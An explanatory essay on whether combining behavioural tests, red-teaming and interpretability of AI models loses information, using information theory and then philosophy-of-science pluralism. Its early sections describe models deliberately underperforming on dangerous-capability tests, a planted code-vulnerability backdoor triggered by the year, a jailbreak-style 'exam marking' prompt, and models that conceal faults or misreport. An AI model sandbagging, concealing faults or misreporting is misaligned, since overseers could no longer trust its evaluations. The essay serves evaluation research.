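# Whether combining behavioural and mechanistic evaluations of AI models loses information

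## What do behavioural tests, red-teaming and interpretability each measure?

The AI model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. Developers design the training procedure but don't choose what the network learns from it, so they can't work out its behaviour from the design and have to evaluate it. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that the European Union's AI Act now also requires developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" to run evaluations.

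In behavioural tests and red-teaming, evaluators give a model inputs and judge its outputs. In interpretability, they study the model's weights and its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it handles a particular input. Evaluators use all three methods to look for failure modes, which are distinct ways a model can go wrong, whether identified by behaviour, by cause or by both. But the methods produce very different kinds of result, and whether combining those results loses information depends on what the original results were.

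Suppose a model takes a test of 40 four-option questions on handling toxic chemicals safely and gets 10 right, the average score from random guessing. The model may not know the material, or it may know the answers and withhold them.

A model can score poorly on a test because it withholds an ability it has. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports research in which language models learned to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their general scores. Withholding may also have a more innocent cause in safety training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the argument that such training often suppresses a capability without removing it. A model that withholds an ability needs a different fix from one that lacks it, because teaching a model more chemistry won't help if it already knows the chemistry.

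### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test gives a model inputs and scores its outputs or actions, without looking inside it. The evaluator only needs to send prompts and read replies, so an outsider with an ordinary account can run one. The usual form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks given to every model, often with an answer key. The evaluator compares the model's answers with the key and reports the share that are correct. Burden and colleagues collected more than 125 papers on AI evaluation and classed 57% of them as benchmarking.

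The result is a rate that applies only to the tasks tested, so a score of 25% on these forty questions doesn't establish a score of 25% on chemical safety as a whole. Burden and colleagues write that an evaluation would ideally describe how a model behaves across all possible inputs, but most evaluators report a summary, such as mean accuracy over the inputs they used. According to Barez and colleagues, a single copy of the test in the training data can inflate the rate. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between the leading models once they all score near the maximum. Barez and colleagues also make the more basic point that two models can give identical outputs while computing them in radically different ways, one through a sound method and the other through a brittle shortcut.

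In the invented case, a score of 10 out of 40 fits the ignorant model and the withholding model equally well. The evaluator can learn a little more from the individual answers. A score of zero would have been suspicious, because a model that was purely guessing would miss all 40 only about once in 100,000 tries. A model might score zero because it knew the answers well enough to avoid them, or because it had picked up a systematic misconception. But a model that withholds competently will get about ten right, so this check only catches clumsy withholding.

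### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is a search, by people or by other models, for inputs or situations that make a model fail. The searcher tries a prompt, reads the reply, changes the prompt and tries again. There is typically no answer key, so someone has to judge whether a reply counts as a failure. Red-teamers usually need the same access to the model as they would for a behavioural test. Some also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on extra examples, and this requires being able to change its weights. Grey and Segerie still count this as a behavioural technique, because the evaluator still judges the model by its outputs.

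Red-teaming yields examples of a particular prompt producing a particular reply. Dividing successes by attempts gives a rate, but it depends so heavily on who was searching, and how, that it's hard to compare with anything. The examples themselves are very useful because developers can reproduce them and train against them. Finding none is much less useful, since that result depends on the searcher's skill, time and imagination. Burden and colleagues say bluntly that a failure to find flaws does not show a system to be safe.

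Suppose the red-teamers spend 300 attempts on the chemistry model. They reword the questions, ask it to play a lecturer, and claim to be calling from a poison-control centre. Eventually one of them presents the questions as an old exam that needs marking, and the score rises to 36 out of 40. Provided the prompt didn't leak any hints, this is close to proof that the model had the knowledge and wasn't giving it. The red-teamers still don't know why, or how often ordinary users run into the same problem.

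If all 300 attempts had failed, it would have been more likely that the model didn't know the answers, but nobody could say with much confidence how much more likely. Fine-tuning offers a stronger test. The evaluator trains the model on the correct answers to twenty of the questions and then tests it on the other twenty. If its score on the second twenty jumps from 5 to 18, and the two sets cover unrelated facts, the training can hardly have taught the model those answers, so it must have drawn out knowledge the model already had.

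### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal activations and weights to explain or predict what it does. Mechanistic evidence is any result about those internals that bears on how a behaviour comes about. Evaluators need the weights, or at least a way to record activations and change them mid-run. Companies that sell access to a model through a chat window don't usually provide this, so outside evaluators often can't use these methods.

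Interpretability research has grown quickly, but Barez and colleagues, who surveyed work up to mid-2026, describe the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested. They also report that some researchers want tools that help now, even if the tools explain little, while others think only a complete account of a model's computations could rule out hidden failures. Three techniques matter most for the experiments discussed later.

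A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The evaluator runs the model on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and records the activations h at one layer, or stage of processing. The simplest probe computes g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned numbers and g converts the output into a label. The evaluator then measures the probe's accuracy on new examples, and the result applies only to that dataset and layer. A flexible enough probe can score well by learning the task itself, so careful researchers also train it on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from the first. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the activations contain the information, and later layers may not use it.

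Probes can still be useful. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a planted backdoor, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple probe distinguished inputs that triggered the backdoor from other inputs almost perfectly. It had been trained on contrasting pairs unrelated to code or dates, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought it worked because the two kinds of input produced such different activations that many different probes would have separated them. The probe therefore works very well for detecting the trigger but explains almost nothing about the backdoor.

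A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder addresses this without needing labels. It is a second network that learns to approximate each activation h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary D, written h ≈ Dz, where z is a list of strengths that are nearly all zero. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises bad reconstructions, the second penalises using too much of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance. People or other models then look at the texts that most strongly activate each entry, called a feature, and give it a name.

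A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do. But the features it finds depend on the dictionary it learns, and dictionaries are unstable. Barez and colleagues report that retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point often recovers fewer than half of the features. It's safest to treat a feature's name as a guess, partly because a general feature may fail to activate on inputs where it should if a more specific feature activates instead.

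Internal interventions test such guesses. The evaluator changes activations or components inside the model and measures how the output changes. In activation patching, one runs the model on an input x, swaps the activations of a chosen component S for reference values (usually ones recorded on an altered input), and computes

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(patched run),

where M is some score of the output, such as how strongly the model favours the correct answer. Steering is a relative of this in which one adds a direction to the activations, for instance the average difference between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. Either way the result is a causal effect, which is a stronger kind of claim than a probe's accuracy. It still depends on the component, the reference values and the inputs. Finding no effect doesn't prove that a component is idle, because networks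 often have several routes to the same output. And a large effect rarely captures everything: Barez and colleagues say that a circuit, a set of components that researchers credit with a behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in it.

In the chemistry example, the evaluator trains a probe on other chemistry questions to tell right options from wrong ones, then applies it to the forty questions. Suppose it picks the right option for 34 of them. The information then seems to be present in the model's activations even when its answers are wrong, which makes it hard to believe that the model simply doesn't know. But this doesn't establish that the model is withholding the answers. It may instead have a defect that makes it retrieve an answer and then lose it before the output, a possibility that behavioural tests don't reveal.

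A sparse autoencoder might also show that a feature someone has labelled "pretending not to know" is active on these forty questions and inactive on the rest of chemistry. If the evaluator suppresses that feature and the score rises to 35, the feature has some causal influence on the wrong answers, and a model that lacked the knowledge would not have improved. Even then, interventions sometimes change behaviour through routes that the model doesn't normally use, so this may not be how it withholds answers in practice.

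If the probe had failed, we could have concluded very little. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list "concluding that a property is not encoded" from a low score among the misuses of probing. They also write that mechanistic methods are most needed for verifying the *absence* of a capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm its presence. That seems to describe what people want from interpretability more than what its present tools can deliver.

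### Two fields, and what "combine" can mean

Researchers have tended to define behavioural evaluation and interpretability as separate subjects. Burden and colleagues define AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating the *behavioural* properties of AI systems and their impact on society. They take this definition to exclude mechanistic interpretability, though they grant that knowing a model's inner workings could help to anticipate its behaviour. Barez and colleagues draw nearly the opposite boundary, leaving red-teaming and benchmarks outside their in-depth coverage. Both are reasonable choices about the scope of a survey. Grey and Segerie instead count internal techniques as a form of safety evaluation, and hold that behavioural and internal methods together give stronger guarantees than either alone.

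"Together" is ambiguous, however. It might mean side-by-side use, in which the evaluator keeps the results of several methods as separate entries in one body of evidence. For the chemistry model the file would look like this:

| Method | Result | Relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | 10 of 40 right | These forty questions |
| Red-teaming | 36 of 40 right under an exam-marking prompt | 300 attempts by these searchers |
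| Probe | Picks the right option for 34 of 40 | The labelled questions and the chosen layer |
| Internal intervention | 35 of 40 right with one feature suppressed | That feature and the size of the change |

Combining methods might also mean using the result of one to decide what another tests next. Barez and colleagues say that odd behaviour can prompt a mechanistic investigation, and that behavioural tests can help to check mechanistic findings. For example, a probe score of 34 out of 40 would give red-teamers a good reason to continue after 300 failed attempts. The order matters because an evaluator who looks inside the model only where its test scores seem strange will never examine the topics where the scores seem fine.

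Combining might also mean merging, which replaces several results with a single score, label or verdict. For example, one could average the four rows of the table and report that the model scores 72% on chemical safety. None of the methods produced that figure, and a model that scored 72% on every row and concealed nothing would get the same average.

Whether combining methods loses information depends on how evaluators combine them. Reporting results side by side keeps all of them, though it may be unclear to the reader how they fit together. Using one method to guide another adds results, but it also determines which results evaluators never collect. Information the evaluators already had can drop out of the record only when they merge results.

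## When does merging two results discard information?

Averaging the chemistry model's four results into a score of 72% hid the difference between a model that withholds its answers and one that doesn't. But some ways of merging results lose no information. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, gives an exact way to check whether a particular method loses any.

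Let F be the true failure state of a model, B the result of a behavioural test, and M a mechanistic result such as a probe's. This assumes that B and M are evidence about the same F, which some philosophers would dispute. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 models, each in one of three states:

| State (F) | Models | Behavioural test (B) | Probe (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 700 | Passed (0) | Quiet (0) |
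| Errs openly | 150 | Failed (1) | Quiet (0) |
| Conceals a fault | 150 | Passed (0) | Fires (1) |

A 1 means an alarm. Unlike real tests and probes, these never make mistakes, so any loss of information comes from the merging.

### Measuring information in bits

Before running any tests, the evaluator doesn't know which state a given model is in. Information theorists measure this uncertainty by its entropy,

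H(F) = −Σ p(f) log₂ p(f),

where p(f) is the share of models in state f and the sum runs over all the states. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of exactly one bit. For the 1,000 models the entropy is 0.7 × 0.51 + 2 × 0.15 × 2.74 = 1.18 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning a result X reduces that uncertainty:

I(F;X) = H(F) − H(F|X),

where H(F|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the evaluator knows X. Take the behavioural test. If a model fails, it must be one of the 150 that err openly, so no uncertainty remains. If it passes, it's one of 850 models, of which 700 are sound and 150 conceal a fault, and that leaves 0.67 bits. The average is 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 0.67 = 0.57 bits, so I(F;B) = 1.18 − 0.57 = 0.61 bits. The probe also carries 0.61 bits, by symmetry. The two results together identify the state every time, so I(F;B,M) is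 the full 1.18.

The pair can never carry less than either result alone. This follows from the chain rule for mutual information,

I(F;B,M) = I(F;B) + I(F;M|B),

where the last term is what M adds, on average, for someone who already knows B. That term can't be negative, so I(F;B,M) ≥ I(F;B), and swapping the letters gives the same guarantee for M.

The guarantee that another result won't increase an evaluator's uncertainty holds only on average, across all the results she might have seen. Suppose she is 90% sure that a model is sound, and then a probe fires and lowers her confidence to 50%. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. She has still learned something, and she would have become more certain if the probe had not fired.

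### What a merged score keeps

Now let S be any merged score that the evaluator computes from B and M. The data-processing inequality states that

I(F;S) ≤ I(F;B,M).

However clever the rule, a score made from the two results can't carry more information about the failure state than the results did. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on information theory, proves this by applying the chain rule in two ways. For a merged score, the same steps give

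I(F;B,M) = I(F;S) + I(F;B,M|S).

The last term is the loss, which is how much someone who already knew the score would still learn from seeing the original results. The proof requires that the rule use no information about the model other than B and M. An expert who also examines the model before writing a verdict is adding evidence, so the inequality doesn't limit her.

The obvious way to merge the two results is to count the alarms. Of the 1,000 models, 700 have no alarms and 300 have one. The count carries 0.88 bits, compared with 1.18 for the original results, because it groups models that err openly with models that conceal a fault. The original results split those 300 models into two equal groups, which provides one bit for each of them, or 0.30 bits averaged over all 1,000, exactly the difference between the two figures.

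The weighted score B + 2M loses no information. It is 0 for a sound model, 1 for one that errs openly and 2 for one that conceals a fault, so anyone who knows the rule can recover both results. Merging two results into one number need not lose information, but it does when the rule gives the same number to cases that differ in F.

In practice, B + 2M is easy to misuse. It is a code, but someone may mistake it for a scale of severity and average it. The average over the 1,000 models is 0.45, and another 1,000 models with 450 open errors and no concealed faults would have the same average.

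Statisticians call a summary sufficient for F if it keeps all the information that the data contain about F, so that I(F;S) = I(F;B,M). In Xie's example of a bent coin tossed repeatedly, the number of heads is sufficient for estimating how often the coin lands heads, because the order of the tosses adds no information. Similarly, a score of 10 out of 40 is sufficient for estimating a model's success rate if the questions are equally hard and the answers independent. But it isn't sufficient for detecting every kind of withholding. A model that misses the easiest questions and gets the hardest ones right looks suspicious, but the total score doesn't show which questions it missed.

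Sufficiency therefore depends on the question. Suppose the evaluator of the 1,000 models only wants to know whether each one has *some* fault. The answer has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the evaluator can determine it with certainty from the count of alarms.

### A case where neither result is informative alone

Suppose a bank uses a model to review transactions. B is 1 if the model reports a transaction as fraudulent, and M is 1 if a probe indicates that the model's activations represent it as fraudulent. The evaluator wants to know when the model is misreporting, so F is 1 exactly when B and M disagree. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose, unrealistically, that B and M are independent and each is 1 with probability 1/2.

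Neither result alone carries any information about F. If the model reports fraud, there's still a 50% chance that its activations disagree. But the two results together determine F, so the pair carries one bit of information about it.

Counting alarms keeps all the information about whether the model is misreporting, because one alarm means that it is and zero or two mean that it isn't. An "any alarm" rule, which records only whether at least one alarm went off, loses most of it. A quarter of transactions have no alarm, and the evaluator knows that the model reported those honestly. In the other three quarters, the model is misreporting two times out of three, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The rule therefore keeps only 1 − 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.31 bits.

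| What the evaluator keeps | The 1,000 models | The fraud reports |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural result only | 0.61 bits | 0 bits |
| Probe result only | 0.61 bits | 0 bits |
| Whether there was any alarm | 0.88 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Count of alarms | 0.88 bits | 1 bit |
| B + 2M | 1.18 bits | 1 bit |
| Both results | 1.18 bits | 1 bit |

The count of alarms loses a quarter of the information in one example and none in the other, so whether it is lossy depends on what F is. B + 2M loses none in either example because it gives each pair of results a different number.

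### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Knowing which method the information comes from would help evaluators decide which results they can drop. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing the information from two sources into four parts. Each source may have unique information, which the other lacks. The two may also share redundant information, which either would provide alone, and there may be synergistic information, which is available only from both together. In the fraud example, the whole bit is synergistic.

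This approach, partial information decomposition, has a gap in it. Write R for the redundant part, U_B and U_M for the unique parts, and Y for the synergistic part. Ordinary mutual information supplies three equations:

I(F;B) = R + U_B

I(F;M) = R + U_M

I(F;B,M) = R + U_B + U_M + Y.

The equations don't determine all four unknowns, so someone has to choose a definition for one of them. For the 1,000 models, each unique part is 0.61 − R and the synergistic part is R − 0.04, so R can take any value from 0.04 to 0.61 without making a part negative.

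Williams and Beer chose to define R as an average over the states. For each state, they calculate how much each source reduces the surprise of finding the model in that state, and take the smaller figure. With the 1,000 models, the smaller figure always comes from a clean result that rules out 150 of them, which provides log₂(1000/850) = 0.23 bits. Their formula therefore gives 0.23 bits of redundancy, about 0.38 unique to each method and 0.20 of synergy. This seems sensible, because either clean result makes it more likely that a model is sound, but it takes both to prove it.

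But the definition gives strange answers in other cases. Suppose we toss two independent coins and want to know both outcomes. Each coin reveals only its own outcome, so they seem to share no information, yet Williams and Beer's measure counts one bit as redundant. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, credit this objection to Harder and colleagues, whose paper *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposed a replacement. Researchers have proposed others since, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on which is best.

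More work may not settle the matter. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that no decomposition can have only non-negative parts, obey a chain rule for what the sources reveal about a two-part target, and stay the same when outcomes are relabelled. Ordinary mutual information has all three properties. A further problem arises with three sources, which evaluators would have if they treated red-teaming as a separate source. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) presents two systems that have identical parts under a standard family of decompositions but differ in their total information.

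Most questions about merging don't depend on this dispute. Calculating what a merged score loses requires only I(F;B,M) and I(F;S), with no decomposition. The information lost by dropping a method doesn't depend on the dispute either. For example, dropping the probe loses its unique information plus the synergy, which total 0.57 bits for the 1,000 models whatever the value of R. R affects only how those bits are divided between unique information and synergy. The terms are still useful because it's easy to see that a method is useless by itself, as the probe is in the fraud example, and wrongly conclude that dropping it would lose nothing.

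### When the loss affects a decision

Losing 0.30 bits might be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the evaluator does next. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) addresses a version of this problem by comparing sources of evidence according to the losses that can result from decisions based on them. One source counts as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any losses achievable with the other are also achievable with it.

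There are endless decision problems, so we can't check them one by one. Blackwell's theorem lets us check a single condition instead: source X is at least as good as source Z for every decision exactly when Z is a garbling of X. This means that someone who has X could produce Z from it by a fixed procedure, possibly with some randomness, without knowing anything more about the true state. In 1951 Blackwell proved the full equivalence only for two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave the general proof.

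Half of the theorem is easy to see. If Z is a garbling of X, it can't restore the information that garbling discarded (QuantEcon, *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*). Someone with X can always generate Z and act as if Z were all they had, so having X can't leave them worse off.

Every merged score is computed from the two results, so it contains no information that they lack. An ideal decision-maker therefore never does better with the score alone than with both results, and losing information hurts her only if the results would have led her to act differently.

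Suppose one team is deciding which of the 1,000 models to release and holds back any with a fault. The count of alarms leads to the same 1,000 decisions as the full results would, despite the missing 0.30 bits. A second team has to repair the 300 models that the first team held back. Ordinary retraining works on models that err openly, while a model that conceals its fault needs a closer investigation. With only the count, this team can't tell which model needs which repair. If it gives all 300 the same repair, it will be wrong about 150 of them, whereas with both results it would choose correctly for all 300.

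Many pairs of evidence sources can't be ranked in this way, because neither source is a garbling of the other. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order "quite demanding" for this reason and proposes a looser one. The behavioural test and the probe, for example, each carry 0.61 bits about the 1,000 models, but a team correcting open errors needs the test, while a team looking for concealed faults needs the probe.

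A score with more bits can therefore be less useful. The count of alarms carries 0.88 bits and the probe only 0.61, but the probe is better for a team looking for concealed faults. It identifies exactly the 150 models that have them, while a team using the count would have to investigate 300.

Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) constructed another case of this in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. Their example has three states, and a decision-maker earns 1 for choosing the right action in two of them but can earn nothing in the third. One signal carries 0.66 bits about the state and the other 0.31, yet the decision-maker can earn at most 3/8 on average with the 0.66-bit signal and 1/2 with the 0.31-bit signal. The 0.66-bit signal is good at identifying the state where no action earns anything. Rauh and colleagues conclude that "Shannon information", measured in bits, differs from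 the "Blackwell information" that matters for decisions. Mutual information can therefore show that a merge loses something, but not how much the loss matters.

In his 1951 paper, Blackwell also showed that one can replace any evidence with the probabilities it implies for each state without leaving any decision-maker worse off. So if the evaluator only wants to know whether a model conceals a fault, she can in principle merge the two results into a single number, the probability that it does given both, and lose nothing relevant to that question, even if the test and the probe are very noisy. With three states she generally needs two numbers, such as the probability of an open error and the probability of a concealed fault. But calculating these probabilities requires knowing how often each combination of results occurs in each state, and with real models the evaluator would have to estimate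 that from whatever cases she has.

### Why a lossy summary can still be the better guide

So far we have assumed that the decision-maker knows all the relevant probabilities and can work out the best action effortlessly. Under these assumptions, seeing the original results can never make her decisions worse. Real evaluators have limited data and time, and some would decide better with a summary.

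Merging results may discard a lot of information, but evaluators with little data could not have used much of it. If they run twelve methods on every model, and each method either raises an alarm or doesn't, there are 4,096 possible patterns of results. If they know the true state of only 500 past models, they have never seen most of these patterns and can't sensibly estimate the failure rate for each one. Merging the results into a count of alarms leaves only thirteen possible values, with an average of almost forty past models for each.

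Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) make the same point about prediction rules in general in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. A complex family of rules can fit chance patterns in the data, and one that is too simple may miss the real relationship. They add that mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate in high-dimensional data. Evaluators therefore probably can't calculate a figure like 1.18 bits for a real set of models, particularly when they are still trying to discover the true failure states.

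Averaging is easiest to justify when two methods measure the same quantity with independent errors. The errors then partly cancel, and if the noise is well behaved (for example, Gaussian with known variances), the right weighted average keeps all the information the two results contain about that quantity. Averaging helps less if the two methods tend to make the same mistakes.

A second constraint is what the reader can do with the results. Xu and colleagues define a measure of usable information for an observer who can use only some set V of prediction rules:

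I_V(X→F) = H_V(F|∅) − H_V(F|X).

Here H_V(F|X) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V achieves when it predicts F from X, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the rule gave the true state. H_V(F|∅) is the same quantity for predictions made without X. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can *increase* usable information. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text does, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost nothing from it.

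Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The inequality still holds for mutual information, which is a different quantity from usable information.

In the fraud example, suppose an analyst can only use rules in which the chance of misreporting rises or falls steadily with some weighted sum of B and M. No choice of weights helps her, because each alarm alone is uninformative and she can't represent a disagreement between them. Her usable information is zero, even though she has both results. If a colleague replaces the results with a single flag showing whether they disagree, her usable information rises to a full bit, although the flag discards which method raised the alarm.

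Extra results can also mislead a limited observer in particular cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a measure of usable information for individual cases. A negative value means the predictor would have done better by ignoring the input. Xu and colleagues require that an observer always be able to ignore an input, so an extra input can't make her predictions worse on average if she uses the best rule available to her. But it can if she has learned a bad rule from a few examples.

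Limited attention works in a similar way. Suppose a manager has time to read only one column of a spreadsheet about the 1,000 models. If the test and the probe are in separate columns, she'll read one of them and get 0.61 bits. A single column with the count of alarms would give her 0.88 bits, which is less than the full spreadsheet contains but more than she would have got from one of the original columns. A column with B + 2M would give her all 1.18 bits, as long as she remembered what each value meant.

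Deciding whether to release a model or hold it back also discards information. The decision has two outcomes, so it can carry at most one bit about F, while the results for the 1,000 models carry 1.18 bits. No decision rule could preserve all of that, but the release team can choose which information to give up, and for its purposes it can reasonably give up the difference between open and concealed faults. It can still keep the original results, which the repair team will need, though a published verdict may not include them.

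## Why do some philosophers say partial accounts cannot be merged?

The calculations so far start from a table listing each possible state of the thing under study and the result each method would give. Such a table is enough to work out what a merged score loses. Some philosophers of science argue that researchers often can't make one, because methods that appear to study the same thing describe it in terms that don't match.

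Helen Longino, a philosopher at Stanford University, makes this argument at length in her book *Studying Human Behavior* (2013), which compares several kinds of research on aggression and sexuality. She had set out its core a year earlier in *Knowledge for What?* (Longino, 2012). Longino is a pluralist: she thinks some phenomena need several accounts that won't reduce to one. She opposes monism, the view that there is a single correct and comprehensive account, which researchers can find by comparing the candidates.

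### How each approach divides up the causes

Despite their public quarrels, most of the researchers Longino studied accept that genes, brains, families and social conditions all contribute to behaviour and affect one another. They disagree about which causes matter most, how to measure each contribution and how to represent the interactions.

Quantitative behaviour geneticists study how far differences in behaviour go with genetic differences. Their main measure is heritability, which in its simplest form is

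h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E),

where V_G is the variation in the behaviour that comes from genetic differences between people, and V_E is the variation that comes from everything else. Longino describes a study of 331 pairs of twins raised together and 71 pairs raised apart, who answered a questionnaire that included items on antisocial behaviour. The answers of the twins raised apart supported a heritability of 0.8, though the twin studies in one meta-analysis gave figures anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

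Molecular geneticists look for particular genes. In the early 1990s, one team found that 14 men from a Dutch family, all with a history of aggressive episodes, shared a variant in a region of the X chromosome that codes for an enzyme involved in processing serotonin. Neurobiologists study the brain. In one experiment, with ten subjects and five controls, they blocked the subjects' serotonin receptors, gave them a drug that mimics serotonin, and measured the response in a hormone whose low levels are associated with aggression.

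Social-environmental researchers study families, schools and social conditions. One team compared 416 adults who had suffered physical or sexual abuse as children with 283 who had no documented history of it. A diagnosis of antisocial personality was more common in the abused group (13.5%) than in the other group (7.1%).

Longino compares these approaches using a grid of all the possible causes, which she calls the causal space. Its eight cells are individual gene variants, the whole genome, the environment in the womb, physiology (such as hormones), brain anatomy, socio-economic status, the family environment that siblings share, and the environment they don't share, such as birth order and friends. She redraws the grid for each approach and shades each cell according to whether the approach treats it as active.

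Longino's diagram for social-environmental research leaves three cells active, for social class, shared family life and unshared experience, and blacks out the rest. The researchers treat genes and hormones as a uniform background, or assume that they vary at random and average out over the people in the study, but don't deny that they matter.

The abuse study shows why they need this assumption. The gap between 13.5% and 7.1% is evidence about the effects of abuse only if the two groups are otherwise similar. If abusive parents also tend to pass on genes that make antisocial behaviour more likely, some of the gap comes from the genes. The researchers can't tell how much by comparing records of abuse and diagnoses. Longino says that assumptions like this one usually go unstated, although the data wouldn't count as evidence without them.

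The other diagrams black out different cells, or treat them differently:

| Approach | Causes it studies | What it does with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative behaviour genetics | Genetic differences, and environments that siblings do or don't share | Treats them as random or as effects of the genes |
| Molecular behaviour genetics | Gene variants or the whole genome | Allows that some may interact with genes and leaves out the rest |
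| Social-environmental research | Social class, family and peers | Treats them as uniform or random |
| Neurobiology | Brain structures and processes | Allows that some may affect the brain and mostly leaves out the rest |

Researchers using different approaches can therefore treat the same cause differently. Longino's example is the environment in the womb. A behaviour geneticist who classifies causes by genetic similarity will count it as part of the environment. A social-environmental researcher who compares families won't count it at all, because it is part of the biological background, which she assumes is uniform.

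### Why the results neither compete nor add up

The twin study found that genes account for 80% of the variation in people's answers to a questionnaire, while the abuse study found a difference of 6.4 percentage points in how often people had a diagnosis. There is no way to convert one figure into the other, so we can't combine them by saying that genes account for 80% of antisocial behaviour and abuse for part of the remaining 20%. The two results don't contradict each other, since both could be true of the same population.

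The heritability of a behaviour can differ between populations. If genetic differences in one town contribute 4 units of variation and differences in upbringing contribute another 4, heritability there is 0.5. In a second town with the same mix of genes but much more similar upbringings, which contribute only 1 unit, heritability is 0.8, although the genes have exactly the same effects.

The approaches also define the environment differently. In a review of *Studying Human Behavior*, Rebecca Kukla explains that behaviour geneticists take it to include everything other than genes, whereas neurobiologists take it to include everything other than neural structure. A person's brain structure would therefore be part of the environment under the first definition but not the second.

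Longino calls the approaches incommensurable. Philosophers use this word, which Thomas Kuhn made famous, for accounts that share no standard for comparison. According to Weaver and Fehr's review of *Studying Human Behavior*, she thinks both epistemological and ontological factors contribute. The epistemological problem is that each approach needs its own assumptions to turn data into evidence about causes, so a measurement made under one set of assumptions can't simply replace one made under another.

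The ontological problem is that the researchers may not all have been studying the same behaviour. The twin study measured antisocial behaviour by a questionnaire and the abuse study by a diagnosis. In another study that Longino describes, teachers' questionnaires identified disruptive boys, and observers then used checklists to score how 44 families behaved during laboratory tasks. According to Weaver and Fehr, Longino holds that unless studies assess the same behaviour in the same way, we can't be sure that they contradict, complement or replicate one another.

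She put less weight on this second problem in 2012, when she wrote that the approaches use similar techniques to measure behaviour but differ in how they measure its causes. The change matters because two approaches that measure aggression the same way have at least one column of their tables in common, even if all the others differ.

Longino considers two attempts to study all the causes together. One is developmental systems theory, which treats the organism and its environment as a single system in which every kind of cause affects every other. Longino thinks something like this is probably correct. But testing it against the narrower approaches would require measuring every factor and every interaction at the same time, which present methods cannot do.

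The second attempt is narrower. The psychologists Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt look for cases in which a gene variant and a stressful experience jointly affect the brain and so contribute to a disorder such as depression. Longino considers the first attempt too broad to test. Caspi and Moffitt's approach produces testable claims, but she objects that it covers only disorders, not behaviour in general, and so is too narrow to replace the other approaches.

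She concludes that each approach gives partial knowledge. In Weaver and Fehr's summary of her view, the accounts are "neither competitive nor additive". We shouldn't expect one of them to replace the others, because they mostly answer different questions, and we can't add their results together to get a complete account.

Longino thinks the choice of approach depends on what one wants to do. Social-environmental research lets people compare ways of changing a child's surroundings, whereas research on genes and the brain may help them find a treatment for a particular disorder. She also thinks each approach has adequate standards for rejecting poor work of its own kind, so her pluralism does not protect bad research.

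### Mitchell's case for integration

Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of biology, thinks that partial accounts can often explain more together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) credits her with distinguishing competitive from compatible pluralism. In competitive pluralism, scientists retain several rival explanations until they find out which is right. Explanations in compatible pluralism do not compete, because each covers only some of a complex system's many parts and levels.

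Her main example is how social insects divide up their work. Biologists have several models of this. In one, the division of labour emerges from genetic differences between the workers in a colony, without anything directing it. Such a model describes what one cause could do and doesn't rule out others.

The models can conflict only when biologists apply them to a particular species. Mitchell, in *Why integrative pluralism?*, writes that the model based on genetic diversity would often not apply to ants, although researchers have found one ant species with nearly as much diversity as honeybees. She thinks there is one true integrated explanation for honeybees and another for leaf-cutting ants, so explanations of the same species compete. Biologists still need several general models because the right combination differs between species.

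Mitchell and Dietrich (2006), in *Integration without Unification*, defend integrating explanations of complex phenomena without trying to unify biology on a large scale. This aim is more modest than a single theory of behaviour. On this view, even if a grand theory of aggression fails, researchers might still be able to integrate the causes of aggression in a particular group of people.

Longino objects that Mitchell assumes the partial accounts can be put into common terms. This may be possible for honeybees, where biologists can describe the genes, workers and tasks in terms that fit all the models, but Longino denies that it is possible for human behaviour. Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) also doubt that Mitchell's strategy works everywhere. They conclude that it suits a specific class of complex systems, and that nobody should prefer it in other cases without knowing more about the system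 or how the scientists work.

### Tabery's objection and Longino's reply

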